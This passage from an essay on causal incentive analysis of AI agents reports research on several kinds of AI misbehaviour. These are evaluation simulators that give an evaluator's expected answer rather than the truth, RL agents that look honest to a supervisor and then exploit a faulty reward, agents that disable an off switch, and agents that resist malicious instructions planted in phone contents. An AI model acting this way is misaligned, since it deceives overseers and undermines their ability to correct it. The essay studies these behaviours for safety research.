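where |*D*| is the number of options at decision *D*, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts the system's choices, and the second measures how well blind guessing does.

In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy in Π that predicts this best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options.

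Rescaling the utility does not change the score, which is zero if the system chooses at random or cannot affect the utility. The score also depends on how hard the task is. In a small grid world, an optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to three, because more policies then do well by chance. When they searched for the utility function that best explained the policy, the score stayed above 32, because the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained it well.

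For a frozen system, the measure gives a different answer from the experiments. The mouse on the icy floor that always goes right scores 0.69 for getting the cheese. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and the mouse still goes right, it scores the same, because a policy that is reliably the worst possible counts as fully goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that they could make such scores negative, but the score with the cheese on the right would still not show that the mouse cannot adapt. They suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

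The score also cannot distinguish ends from means in this case. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a variable blocks every path from a decision to a target, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. The mouse therefore scores at least as high for reaching the right-hand square as for getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues can distinguish the two with their experiments.

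The score also depends on the choice of variables. Any policy that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares a model's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

### What remains of the embedded-agency objection

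Experiments can settle some choices about where to draw decision nodes, but they leave most of the assumptions inside those nodes in place. For example, a recommender might write a program on Monday to choose Tuesday's posts. To find out whether that program is a chance node or a second decision, an experimenter can hold Monday's rule fixed, change how Tuesday's users react, and see whether the program's rule changes. The program is a second decision if its rule changes and a chance node otherwise. But if both decisions aim for the same clicks, the procedure assigns them to one agent even if they belong to different agents, as it did with the human and the robot.

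Which variables an experiment identifies as decisions also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. If all three are included, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the reading is left out instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility. All three diagrams are reasonable descriptions of the same situation.

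MacDermott and colleagues add that the experimenter has to say which variables are mechanisms. The cheese's location can be modelled as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees or as a mechanism that it learns about. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the second version, although both versions describe essentially the same situation.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system is an agent always depends on prior choices about its boundary, which variables could be the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of doing so. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for the choice of variables. Two analysts who agree on a list of variables and on what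 each experiment means must arrive at the same diagram. They can also test whether a short list faithfully summarises a longer one, a check they lack when they draw the decision node by hand.

A list of variables can still omit the most important one. If nobody lists the code that predicts clicks, no experiment on the listed variables will reveal that the recommender has learned to edit that code. The experimenter also stands outside the system and can reset all its mechanisms. Demski and Garrabrant's agent with the two banknotes can't do this, so it has to predict what would happen using whatever model of itself and the world it has.

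## What follows when the agent's model differs from the designer's

An agent that plans must use the model it has learned. That model may lack an arrow the designer drew, or contain one that does not exist in the world. Whether the difference changes the agent's behaviour depends on how the agent arrived at its policy.

### Selected and planned policies

In the recommender example, political posts polarise half of the users and average 0.6 clicks each, while apolitical posts average 0.5. Suppose the system learns by trial and error, showing each kind of post to 1,000 new users. It gets about 600 clicks from one group and 500 from the other, and shows political posts from then on. It needs no representation of opinions. Opinions lie on the path from posts to clicks in the real world, and real clicks determine which policy the system learns, so the designer's diagram predicts its behaviour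 correctly. This requires training to credit a post with the clicks that come after opinions have changed. If training counted only clicks from users who were still moderate, political posts would average 0.4 and the system would settle on apolitical ones.

A planner instead uses its own model to calculate the expected clicks for each kind of post, and shows the kind with more. Suppose its model correctly treats new users as moderate and has the right click rates for polarised and moderate users, but has no arrow from posts to opinions. It calculates 0.4 expected clicks for a political post and 0.5 for an apolitical one, so it shows apolitical posts. An analyst who used the true diagram would find an instrumental control incentive on opinions and expect the system to polarise people. To predict this system, she has to use its own diagram, which has no path from the decision to opinions.

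The planner's good behaviour also depends on where it gets its numbers. Suppose it estimates the share of polarised users from past records. If a fraction *s* of past users saw political posts, half of those became polarised, so the share in the records is *s*/2. The planner thinks this share will stay the same whatever it shows, so it expects a political post to earn

$$0.4 + 0.4 \times \frac{s}{2} = 0.4 + 0.2s$$

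This is more than 0.5 if *s* is. A planner that inherits the records of a mostly apolitical site shows apolitical posts, and its new records confirm its estimate. If the site was mostly political, the planner shows political posts and polarises half of its users. In its own diagram it has no incentive to polarise anyone, because it assumes those users would be polarised anyway.

An agent is in what economists call a personal equilibrium when its actions produce data that justify those actions once the agent fits its diagram to the data. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) surveys this research, much of which builds on work by the economist Ran Spiegler. Spiegler also worked out when a wrong diagram does not harm the agent's choice. Roughly, an agent that observes nothing before acting correctly predicts the results of its action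 if its diagram directly connects the action and all the outcomes it cares about to one another, and no other variable in the diagram causes the action or any of those outcomes.

A planner whose model contains only posts and clicks meets this condition. It learns that political posts earn 0.6 and shows them. It therefore gets more clicks, and does more harm, than a planner whose model includes opinions but leaves out the arrow.

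| System | Instrumental control incentive on opinions in its own model | Posts it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Learns by trial and error | It needs no model | Political |
| Plans with the true diagram | Yes | Political |
| Plans with no variable for opinions | No | Political |
| Plans without the arrow, from mostly apolitical records | No | Apolitical |
| Plans without the arrow, from mostly political records | No | Political |

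### Wrong arrows

A wrong arrow in an agent's diagram can make it pursue something that the true diagram gives it no reason to pursue. In Spiegler's Dieter's Dilemma, a disease causes a harmless symptom, and a dietary supplement hides the symptom without affecting the disease. The true diagram is supplement → symptom ← disease. The dieter thinks the symptom causes the disease, so her diagram is supplement → symptom → disease. She cares only about the disease, and she takes the supplement because she thinks it will help prevent it.

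Suppose she has the disease on half of all days and loses 100 on each of them. The supplement costs 40 a dose, and the symptom appears whenever she has the disease and hasn't taken it. If she takes it on a quarter of days, she has the disease on every day with the symptom and on 20% of the days without it. She concludes that the supplement cuts her risk from 60% to 20%. That reduction is worth 40 to her, the same as the price, so she has no reason to change her habit. The supplement seems less effective the more often she takes it, so if she cut back, she would want to take more. The supplement has no effect on the disease, so taking it loses her 10 a day on average.

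The test for an instrumental control incentive still gives the right answer on the true diagram, because hiding the symptom gains her nothing, but it does not predict what she does.

Ambuehl and colleagues also describe a marketer, from a model in Schumacher and Thysen's *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations* (2022), who decides whether to make cold calls. The calls raise sales by informing customers but lower them by damaging the firm's reputation. Her diagram leaves out the effect on reputation.

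Suppose the firm sells 20 units a week without calls, informing customers adds 30, and a bad reputation takes away 20. With calls, it sells 30. The marketer calls every week, so the reputation is always bad, and she thinks it would be bad even without the calls. She therefore expects sales of 0 if she stops, and believes her calls add 30 sales when they add only 10. If she values the effort of calling at 15 a week, she will make the calls for a commission of 0.5 per sale. A marketer with the true diagram would want 1.5.

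As long as she keeps calling, she expects 30 sales a week and gets them, so nothing contradicts her beliefs. She is wrong only about what would happen if she stopped. Schumacher and Thysen show that, under mild restrictions, such an agent has correct beliefs about the results of what she actually does, and that the firm's best contract therefore does not exploit her. A designer therefore can't conclude that an agent's diagram is right just because the agent predicts its own results accurately.

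More experience does not always correct such errors. Spiegler's dieter never checks whether she is ill less often on days when she takes the supplement. Ambuehl and colleagues cite theoretical work on agents who start by ignoring a variable and become more convinced that the variables they track are the important ones. Another study found this pattern among seaweed farmers. But a recommender that checked would find the arrow from posts to opinions once its records included both kinds of post. A missing arrow is therefore most likely to stay missing if the system has tried only one course of action or its builders fixed the structure of its model in advance.

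### What behaviour reveals about the agent's model

A designer can usually observe what an agent does and the results, but not the model it uses to decide. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well the designer can predict the agent's decisions in a new environment. Their earlier theorems assumed that the designer knew the agent's policy under every local change to the environment, but here the designer may have seen the agent act only in the training environment.

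Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some structural causal model, whatever its architecture. They also assume **grounding**, which means that for every decision the agent could take, its model gives the same probabilities as the real training environment. The planner with no arrow from posts to opinions isn't grounded, because it is wrong about how often political posts polarise people. They think grounding may be a reasonable assumption for systems trained by reinforcement learning.

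Many different models can be grounded in the same environment. Suppose the environment changes and the agent knows how it changed. The agent is **weakly predictable** if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better according to every model that fits the data. It is **strongly predictable** if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

In their medical example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. The system knows how each treatment affects recovery in its usual patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Two models fit all the training data:

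| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers in training with | Recovers on the second drug, model 1 | Recovers on the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Poor | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B only | A only |
| **Share recovering** | | A 0.4, B 0.6 | A 0.2, B 0.8 | A 0.8, B 0.4 |

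The system will choose treatment B for the new patients if its model is model 1, and treatment A if its model is model 2.

The two models agree on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good. The other types make up 60% of patients, and the training data contain no information about how they would do with good blood pressure. In the worst case for B, all of them recover with A and none with B, so B's advantage is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for A, the reverse happens, and A's advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

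The first theorem generalises this calculation. For a utility of 0 or 1 and an agent that observes nothing before it decides, an intervention that sets *Z* to *z* allows the observer to rule out a decision *d\** if and only if some other decision *d* satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1, z) > P_{d^*}(Y=1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

where *Y* is the utility and the subscript shows which decision the agent takes. The right-hand side counts every case that the intervention would change as a success for *d\**. The test is therefore easier to pass if *z* was already common in training. For example, suppose that 90% of patients have good blood pressure, and that 80% of all patients have good blood pressure and recover with B, but only 30% do with A. Then 0.8 is more than 0.3 + 0.1, and the observer can be sure that the agent won't choose A.

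From the original environment alone, the observer can at best use this theorem to learn that the agent won't change its behaviour. She can never learn that it will, because the data always fit a model in which blood pressure is only a sign of the patient's condition and has no effect on recovery. Under that model, the second drug makes no difference, so the agent keeps to its usual treatment.

The same calculation applies to the recommender. Suppose the designers find a way to keep every user moderate. In the original environment, users who saw political posts and stayed moderate contributed 0.2 clicks per user shown such posts. The data don't show how often the polarised half would have clicked if they had stayed moderate, so political posts could now get anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 clicks per user. Apolitical posts would still get 0.5.

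A grounded agent could believe either of the two recommender diagrams compared earlier, which give 0.4 with an arrow from opinions to clicks and 0.6 without it. We therefore cannot tell from its behaviour in training whether it treats polarisation as a means of getting clicks.

Bellot and colleagues prove several related results:

- Grounding in more environments narrows the range of possible behaviour.
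- If the agent knows that some part of the environment will change, but the nature of the change is completely unknown, the observer can't rule out anything.
- Behaviour never shows whether the agent believes its decisions are counterfactually fair. Whatever it does, some model that fits the data makes a person's race or gender irrelevant to the outcome, and another makes it matter a great deal.

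The assumption that the agent shares the designer's goal can also be relaxed. Suppose the medical system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured recovery in at least 90% of cases where the patient recovers. The two worst cases then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both fall to −1, and the data are useless.

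### When the goal differs too

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows what can go wrong when the agent's goal is uncertain, in the case of training a system to report what it believes, even about variables that the developers cannot observe. The paper uses one diagram for the true environment and a subjective one for the agent's beliefs. An answer is *truthful* if it is true in the first diagram and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the second. For example, a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes has no arrow in his subjective diagram from the player's position to their signals. If he overrules a correct signal because of this belief, his decision is honest but not truthful.

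For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same. Rewarding true answers could still fail to produce honesty, because the rewards come from an evaluator who may be wrong.

Suppose a system judges whether code is correct and receives a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches an engineer's. In training, the engineer is always right. The system's learned goal could then be to give the true answer or to give the answer the engineer would give. The paper calls this **goal-environment ambiguity**, meaning that two utility functions have the same optimal policies under every training distribution.

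After training, the system receives code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. It reports the fault if its goal is truth, but says the code is correct if its goal is to match the engineer's judgment. The paper calls the second kind of system an **evaluation simulator**.

The first of the paper's two main theorems covers training in which the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose 2% of the training examples contain a timing fault that the engineer always misses. A system that knows about the fault and reports it will match her answers 98% of the time, while an evaluation simulator will always match them. According to the theorem, every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, and dishonest. Random mistakes by the engineer need not have this effect, because the true answer may still be the best guess of what she will say.

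The proof that the system is dishonest depends on the assumption that the system knows better than the engineer. This assumption rests on Richens and Everitt's theorems about robust agents, which cover only decisions that do not affect the environment, so the proof is limited to those decisions too. A system that is capable only on its training data might have picked up the engineer's blind spot, in which case it would honestly give the same wrong answer.

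The second theorem covers an evaluator who is always right in training but would make mistakes under some other distribution. In this case, training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the training method is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either.

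The theorem's conclusion follows largely from this condition. If two agents do equally well in training and the method might produce either, it might produce the worse one. The theorem gives no probability for this, and real training methods may favour one agent, for instance because its policy is easier to learn. Developers who want a guarantee of honesty still have to show that their method isn't indifferent between the two, and they cannot show that from the training scores.

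The evaluation simulator is an example of **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent performs optimally on the training objective during training, then competently pursues a different goal in a new environment and performs very badly on the original objective. The same problem can make a redesigned objective fail. Suppose engineers reward the recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions, and train it in a simulator where opinions never change. Predicted and actual clicks are then the same, and apolitical posts score higher on both, by 0.5 to 0.4.

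If the system has learned to pursue actual clicks and later discovers that political posts polarise real users, it will show them political posts to earn 0.6. The engineers removed the path from influenced opinions to the reward in their diagram, but the system's own diagram has a different utility node, and a path from influenced opinions still leads to it.

### Variables the agent does not have

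Both papers let the arrows in the agent's diagram differ from those in the designer's but assume that the two diagrams contain the same variables. The paper on latent knowledge also assumes that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes and that the developers' questions refer unambiguously to a variable in the agent's model.

If the agent's model has different variables from the designer's, grounding is undefined, because the agent's model gives no probabilities for the events that the observer has recorded. The bounds on behaviour are then undefined too. Suppose the designers tell the recommender that all its users will stay moderate, but its model contains only posts and clicks. The model has no variable for opinions to change, so the recommender still expects 0.6 clicks from political posts and keeps showing them, even if they now earn only 0.4. A designer who assumed that the model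 included opinions and their effect on clicks would expect the recommender to switch to other posts.

The definition of honesty also fails. If a developer asks the same system whether a post changed a user's opinion, its model makes no answer most probable because it has no variable for the user's opinion. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves this problem to future work.

An agent can also group things differently from the designer. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that economists treat output, unemployment and the money supply as separate variables, while other people may think of them all as "the economy". Someone with only that one variable can't represent a policy that changes the money supply and leaves the rest alone. She may expect everything else to move with the money supply, and an analyst who models her decision with three separate variables would then misjudge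 how she expects the policy to turn out.

Telling the agent about a missing variable can create new errors. In a theoretical example by Burkovskaya and Starkov, a worker notices that educated people earn more. In fact intelligence affects both education and salary, but he has never considered intelligence and thinks that salary affects education. Someone then tells him, truthfully, that experience is related to salary but not to education. If salary affected education, experience would be related to education too, so he concludes that education affects salary. This belief is also wrong, and it gives him a reason to get a degree to raise his salary.

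To check by causal abstraction whether the agent's variables match her own, the designer would need the agent's model as well as hers.

### Finding out what the agent's model is

Designers can learn more about the agent's model by testing the agent in more environments. Suppose they tell the recommender that opinions can no longer change, and do not retrain it. A planner with the true diagram will switch to apolitical posts, but a frozen policy learned by trial and error will not, and neither will a planner with no variable for opinions. The test therefore shows whether the system uses the arrow from posts to opinions, but a failure to switch has more than one explanation.

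Tests are less helpful for detecting an evaluation simulator, because it differs from an honest system only where the evaluator is wrong. Developers can extend what they can check, for example by planting faults in code so that they know the right answer even if the engineer would miss it. The paper on latent knowledge compares such progress to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. According to the paper, some facts of interest will probably always remain out of reach, and its second theorem applies if the evaluator would make a mistake under even one distribution outside training.

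Another approach, reading the system's internal representations, would avoid the limits that both papers prove, because those limits apply to evidence from behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests using such methods to provide feedback during training, but it offers no tested solution. A method that learns from labelled examples to recognise the system's beliefs has the same weakness as the training. On every example that the engineer labels correctly, the system's belief about the code matches its prediction of her answer, so the method may learn to recognise the prediction instead of the belief.

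A third approach is to elicit the agent's causal model from its choices. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) outlines a doctoral project on this. Its example is a smart sprinkler whose utility depends on the lawn's humidity and the water it wastes. Because the sprinkler's decision affects the humidity, the task requires Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan's extension of the theorem on robust agents. The project's next step is to determine which kinds of task, levels of capability and prior knowledge make it possible to recover a causal model.

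Ceriscioli also aims to find out what suboptimal agents believe, such as which parts of their environment they think are safe to manipulate. This would be the most useful result for incentive analysis, because an agent with a wrong diagram is usually suboptimal. It is difficult because an agent may make the same bad choices whether its model is wrong, it plans badly or it has a different goal.

Similar problems arise in research on people. Ambuehl and colleagues report a proof by Ellis and Thysen that an analyst can largely identify a person's subjective diagram from choices in a single dataset. The simplest version of the result assumes that the analyst knows the person's utility function, that the person's random errors follow a particular formula, that the diagram has no colliders between unconnected causes, and that the person makes no mistakes in fitting the diagram to data.

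Ambuehl and Huang had people interact with a system of three yes-or-no variables for 100 rounds, then state how likely each outcome would be after each possible intervention and draw a diagram of what they thought caused what. The stated probabilities predicted people's choices well, but the diagrams predicted neither the choices nor the stated probabilities. If AI systems are similar, a designer would learn more by asking a system about particular interventions than by having it draw its diagram. An evaluation simulator, however, would give whatever answers it expected her to believe.

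## Do trained systems behave as the diagrams predict?

Researchers have tested the predictions of causal diagrams on a few trained systems. The clearest results come from small reinforcement-learning agents, because the experimenters know the learning algorithm and every parameter of the environment. The evidence about language models is newer and harder to interpret.

### When a supervisor overrides the agent

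*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what an agent learns when a supervisor sometimes replaces its action with another. For example, a safety driver may take the wheel to keep a self-driving car on the road. The designers don't want the car to learn to rely on the driver or prevent the driver from stepping in.

In their model, the policy proposes an action, and a separate override rule determines which action is taken. That rule may depend on the whole policy. An agent could adapt by steering towards situations where the supervisor interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch. It could also change its policy to avoid triggering an override in the current situation.

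How an agent adapts depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimate of future reward for the action that actually happened. It values the next state by the action with the highest estimate there, even if the supervisor always blocks that action. Sarsa values the next state by a single next action, which in *Empirical Sarsa* is the one that happens after any override and in *Virtual Sarsa* is drawn from the agent's own policy. Evolution strategies search for whole policies with a high total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions.

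Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state during training. Empirical Sarsa, if it converges, accounts for overrides of future actions but not of the current one. A policy that maximises total reward accounts for both.

The test used a small environment with a faulty reward function. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Doing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the fault earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the fault in simulation, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

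| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward, from the rules above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning counts the loss of 3 against aborting rather than exploiting, so it keeps choosing reality. Empirical Sarsa counts the loss against entering reality, so it avoids reality but still exploits the fault wherever it ends up. Evolution strategies find a policy that looks honest to the supervisor and then exploits the fault. An agent honest everywhere would average a reward of 1.8. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa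 are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward function is faulty.

They also used two grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017, with 15 runs of each algorithm. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, which makes its later moves erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Virtual Sarsa was less stable, with some runs moving back and forth between strategies late in training.

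A designer can get Q-learning to behave well in both worlds by choosing which move the algorithm records. If it records the move the agent intended instead of the one it made while drunk, Q-learning treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

These experiments also tested a rival explanation. Leike and colleagues had found that Sarsa adapts to overrides and Q-learning ignores them, and suggested this was because Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns the value of a different one. Virtual Sarsa also learns the value of its own policy, yet it ignored overrides as Q-learning did, so their explanation was wrong.

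All four algorithms faced the same environments, so a diagram of the environment alone could not predict what each would learn. Langlois and Everitt instead use the diagram to represent the objective that the algorithm optimises, whose structure can differ from the true causal structure. They could draw only part of the diagram for Empirical Sarsa, because its objective is not a well-defined optimisation problem. Their convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate estimate for every state and action, and their main environment has three states. The results are good evidence for the theory in such cases, but they don't show how a large neural network would respond to a supervisor.

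### Deception and intention

Applying these ideas to more complicated systems requires a way to tell what a system is trying to bring about. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Ward, Everitt and colleagues, formally defines deception and gives graphical criteria for it. According to the publication list of Causal Incentives, a research group that includes Everitt, the paper illustrates the definition with experiments on reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

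Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, then developed a definition of intention, on which ideas such as deception depend. It builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, which asks whether another policy would do as well if the result were guaranteed. Leaving out some refinements, a policy π is intended to produce the outcome of *Y* if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

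$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

On the right, the agent follows the alternative policy, but *Y* takes the value it would have had under π.

In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth 4 to him and the insurance pays 10, so burning it earns him 6 and leaving it alone earns 0. If the insurance company were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would earn 10, so he wouldn't burn it. This means he intends to collect the insurance. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still earn 0, so he would still burn it. This means he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

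Since the arrows show only which intentions are possible, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the system intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with the definition of intention for an agent that behaves optimally under every intervention and departs from its usual policy only when another is strictly better.

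They first applied the test to published experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left and collects a coin. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that game, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with the coin in many different places collected it wherever it was, and did not run to the end when the coin was in front of it. By the test, this agent intended to get the coin.

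A training diagram with the coin as its utility would be the same for both agents. Only the second agent pursued the coin, and the difference appeared only when someone moved it. This is evidence that the variety of training levels affects which goal an agent learns.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change means that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help. In another example, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it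 first hinted at monkeys.

A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the new sentence made it prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful.

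The sentence that guarantees the outcome can therefore also change what the system knows or is trying to do. An experimenter could check for this by adding other sentences that mention the explosive without guaranteeing the outcome. The "apple" variation is a control of this sort. But Ward and colleagues used single exchanges and judged them by whether the reply changed in meaning, so their examples show how the test works but not how often GPT-4 has these intentions.

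### Do language models use all their abilities?

Incentive analysis assumes that a system does nearly the best it can. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests a version of this assumption by asking whether a model puts its abilities to full use. Its score is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} E[R_{\pi'}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

where *R* is the total reward, π is what the model does, π₀ chooses at random, and Π_c is the set of policies available to something with the same abilities. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and its abilities would allow 17 cm, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

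The tasks involve three to five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the first task, the model has to build the highest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the second, it is told the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also has to build the towers, while some of its moves go wrong and irrelevant text interrupts it. The fourth combines all of these.

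The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing it on each step separately, such as measuring one block or listing the possible towers. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every step as well as it had in those tests. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

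Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall short on the first and fourth tasks, but the gaps were too small to be certain. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

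Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it did not, and its towers were worse than they could have been.

An influence diagram of the first task predicts instead that an optimal agent would keep measuring until further readings were very unlikely to change its choice, since measurements are free and bear on the reward. If two blocks are 9 and 9.5 cm tall, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 35% of the time, while averaging 25 readings of each reduces this to about 3%. The models understand the task, but most of them don't fully act on the value of information in it.

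The researchers considered other explanations. Long conversations can make language models less accurate, but the Gemini models generally did better when led through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the first task, but not to the level its abilities would allow. The researchers also suggest that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, which would conflict with taking many measurements.

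If so, the diagram should include a second utility node for speed, and the models might be close to optimal. An analyst can nearly always find an addition like this after seeing the results, so it is difficult to count any behaviour against the theory. The scores also come from one set of simple tasks and from models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Agents that draw their own diagrams

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, used influence diagrams to change a system's behaviour. Before a language-model agent acts, a model draws an influence diagram of the task, with utility nodes for helpfulness and safety. A program converts the diagram to text and adds it to the agent's instructions. The agent must then identify which node corresponds to its current step and what harm could follow. After each step, the model can revise the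 diagram based on what happened.

In one test, a user asked an agent to forward the latest text message, which contained a verification code. An agent whose diagram had a utility node called "Privacy Violation" asked for the user's consent. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt wrote that it should not share sensitive information, then shared the message.

Hahm and colleagues tested agents that operate a phone (MobileSafetyBench), agents that run computer code (RedCode-Exec) and agents that receive harmful requests (AgentHarm). With GPT-4o, the diagrams raised the refusal rate on risky tasks by 54, 16 and 13 percentage points respectively, compared with each benchmark's safety prompt. On RedCode-Exec, the agent refused 18% of risky tasks with a basic prompt, 31% with the safety prompt and 47% with the diagram. It still completed 42% of the harmful code tasks.

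The revisions mattered most when the danger appeared during the task. On the phone tests, GPT-4o refused 80% of risky tasks with revisions and 37% without them. On the code tests, where the danger is usually in the original request, the figures were 46.9% and 46.4%. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also made some agents less helpful, partly because they asked for consent before reading ordinary text messages.

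These gains do not show that the diagrams were correct. Before the agent uses a diagram, a program checks it for loops, disconnected parts and other structural faults, but it cannot verify that an arrow represents a real causal effect. Hahm and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B added incorrect nodes to their diagrams when the phone's contents included malicious instructions. Of ten such attacks, GPT-4o resisted seven with the diagrams and one without them, while Qwen2.5-72B resisted three either way.

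Even a wrong diagram might help, because drawing it makes the model list possible harms before acting. When Hahm and colleagues had the smaller GPT-4o-mini draw the diagrams for GPT-4o on the code tests, the refusal rate stayed at 47%. Either the smaller model's diagrams were just as good, or their quality made little difference. Giving some agents diagrams with the same nodes but scrambled arrows would help separate these explanations, but the experiments did not include this. The experiments also didn't apply the incentive tests to the diagrams, so they are evidence about a prompting method, not about whether the tests predict behaviour.

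### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

As AI systems have become more capable, reports of troubling behaviour have increased, but the evidence about its causes has not always improved. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents in a security test seemed driven mainly to learn how the test was scored.

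An analyst could draw the scoring rule as a chance node with an arrow to the reward, and the graph would then admit value of information for it. The same would be true of anything else that affects the score, such as the answers to the test, so the graph doesn't predict which of these the agents would pursue.

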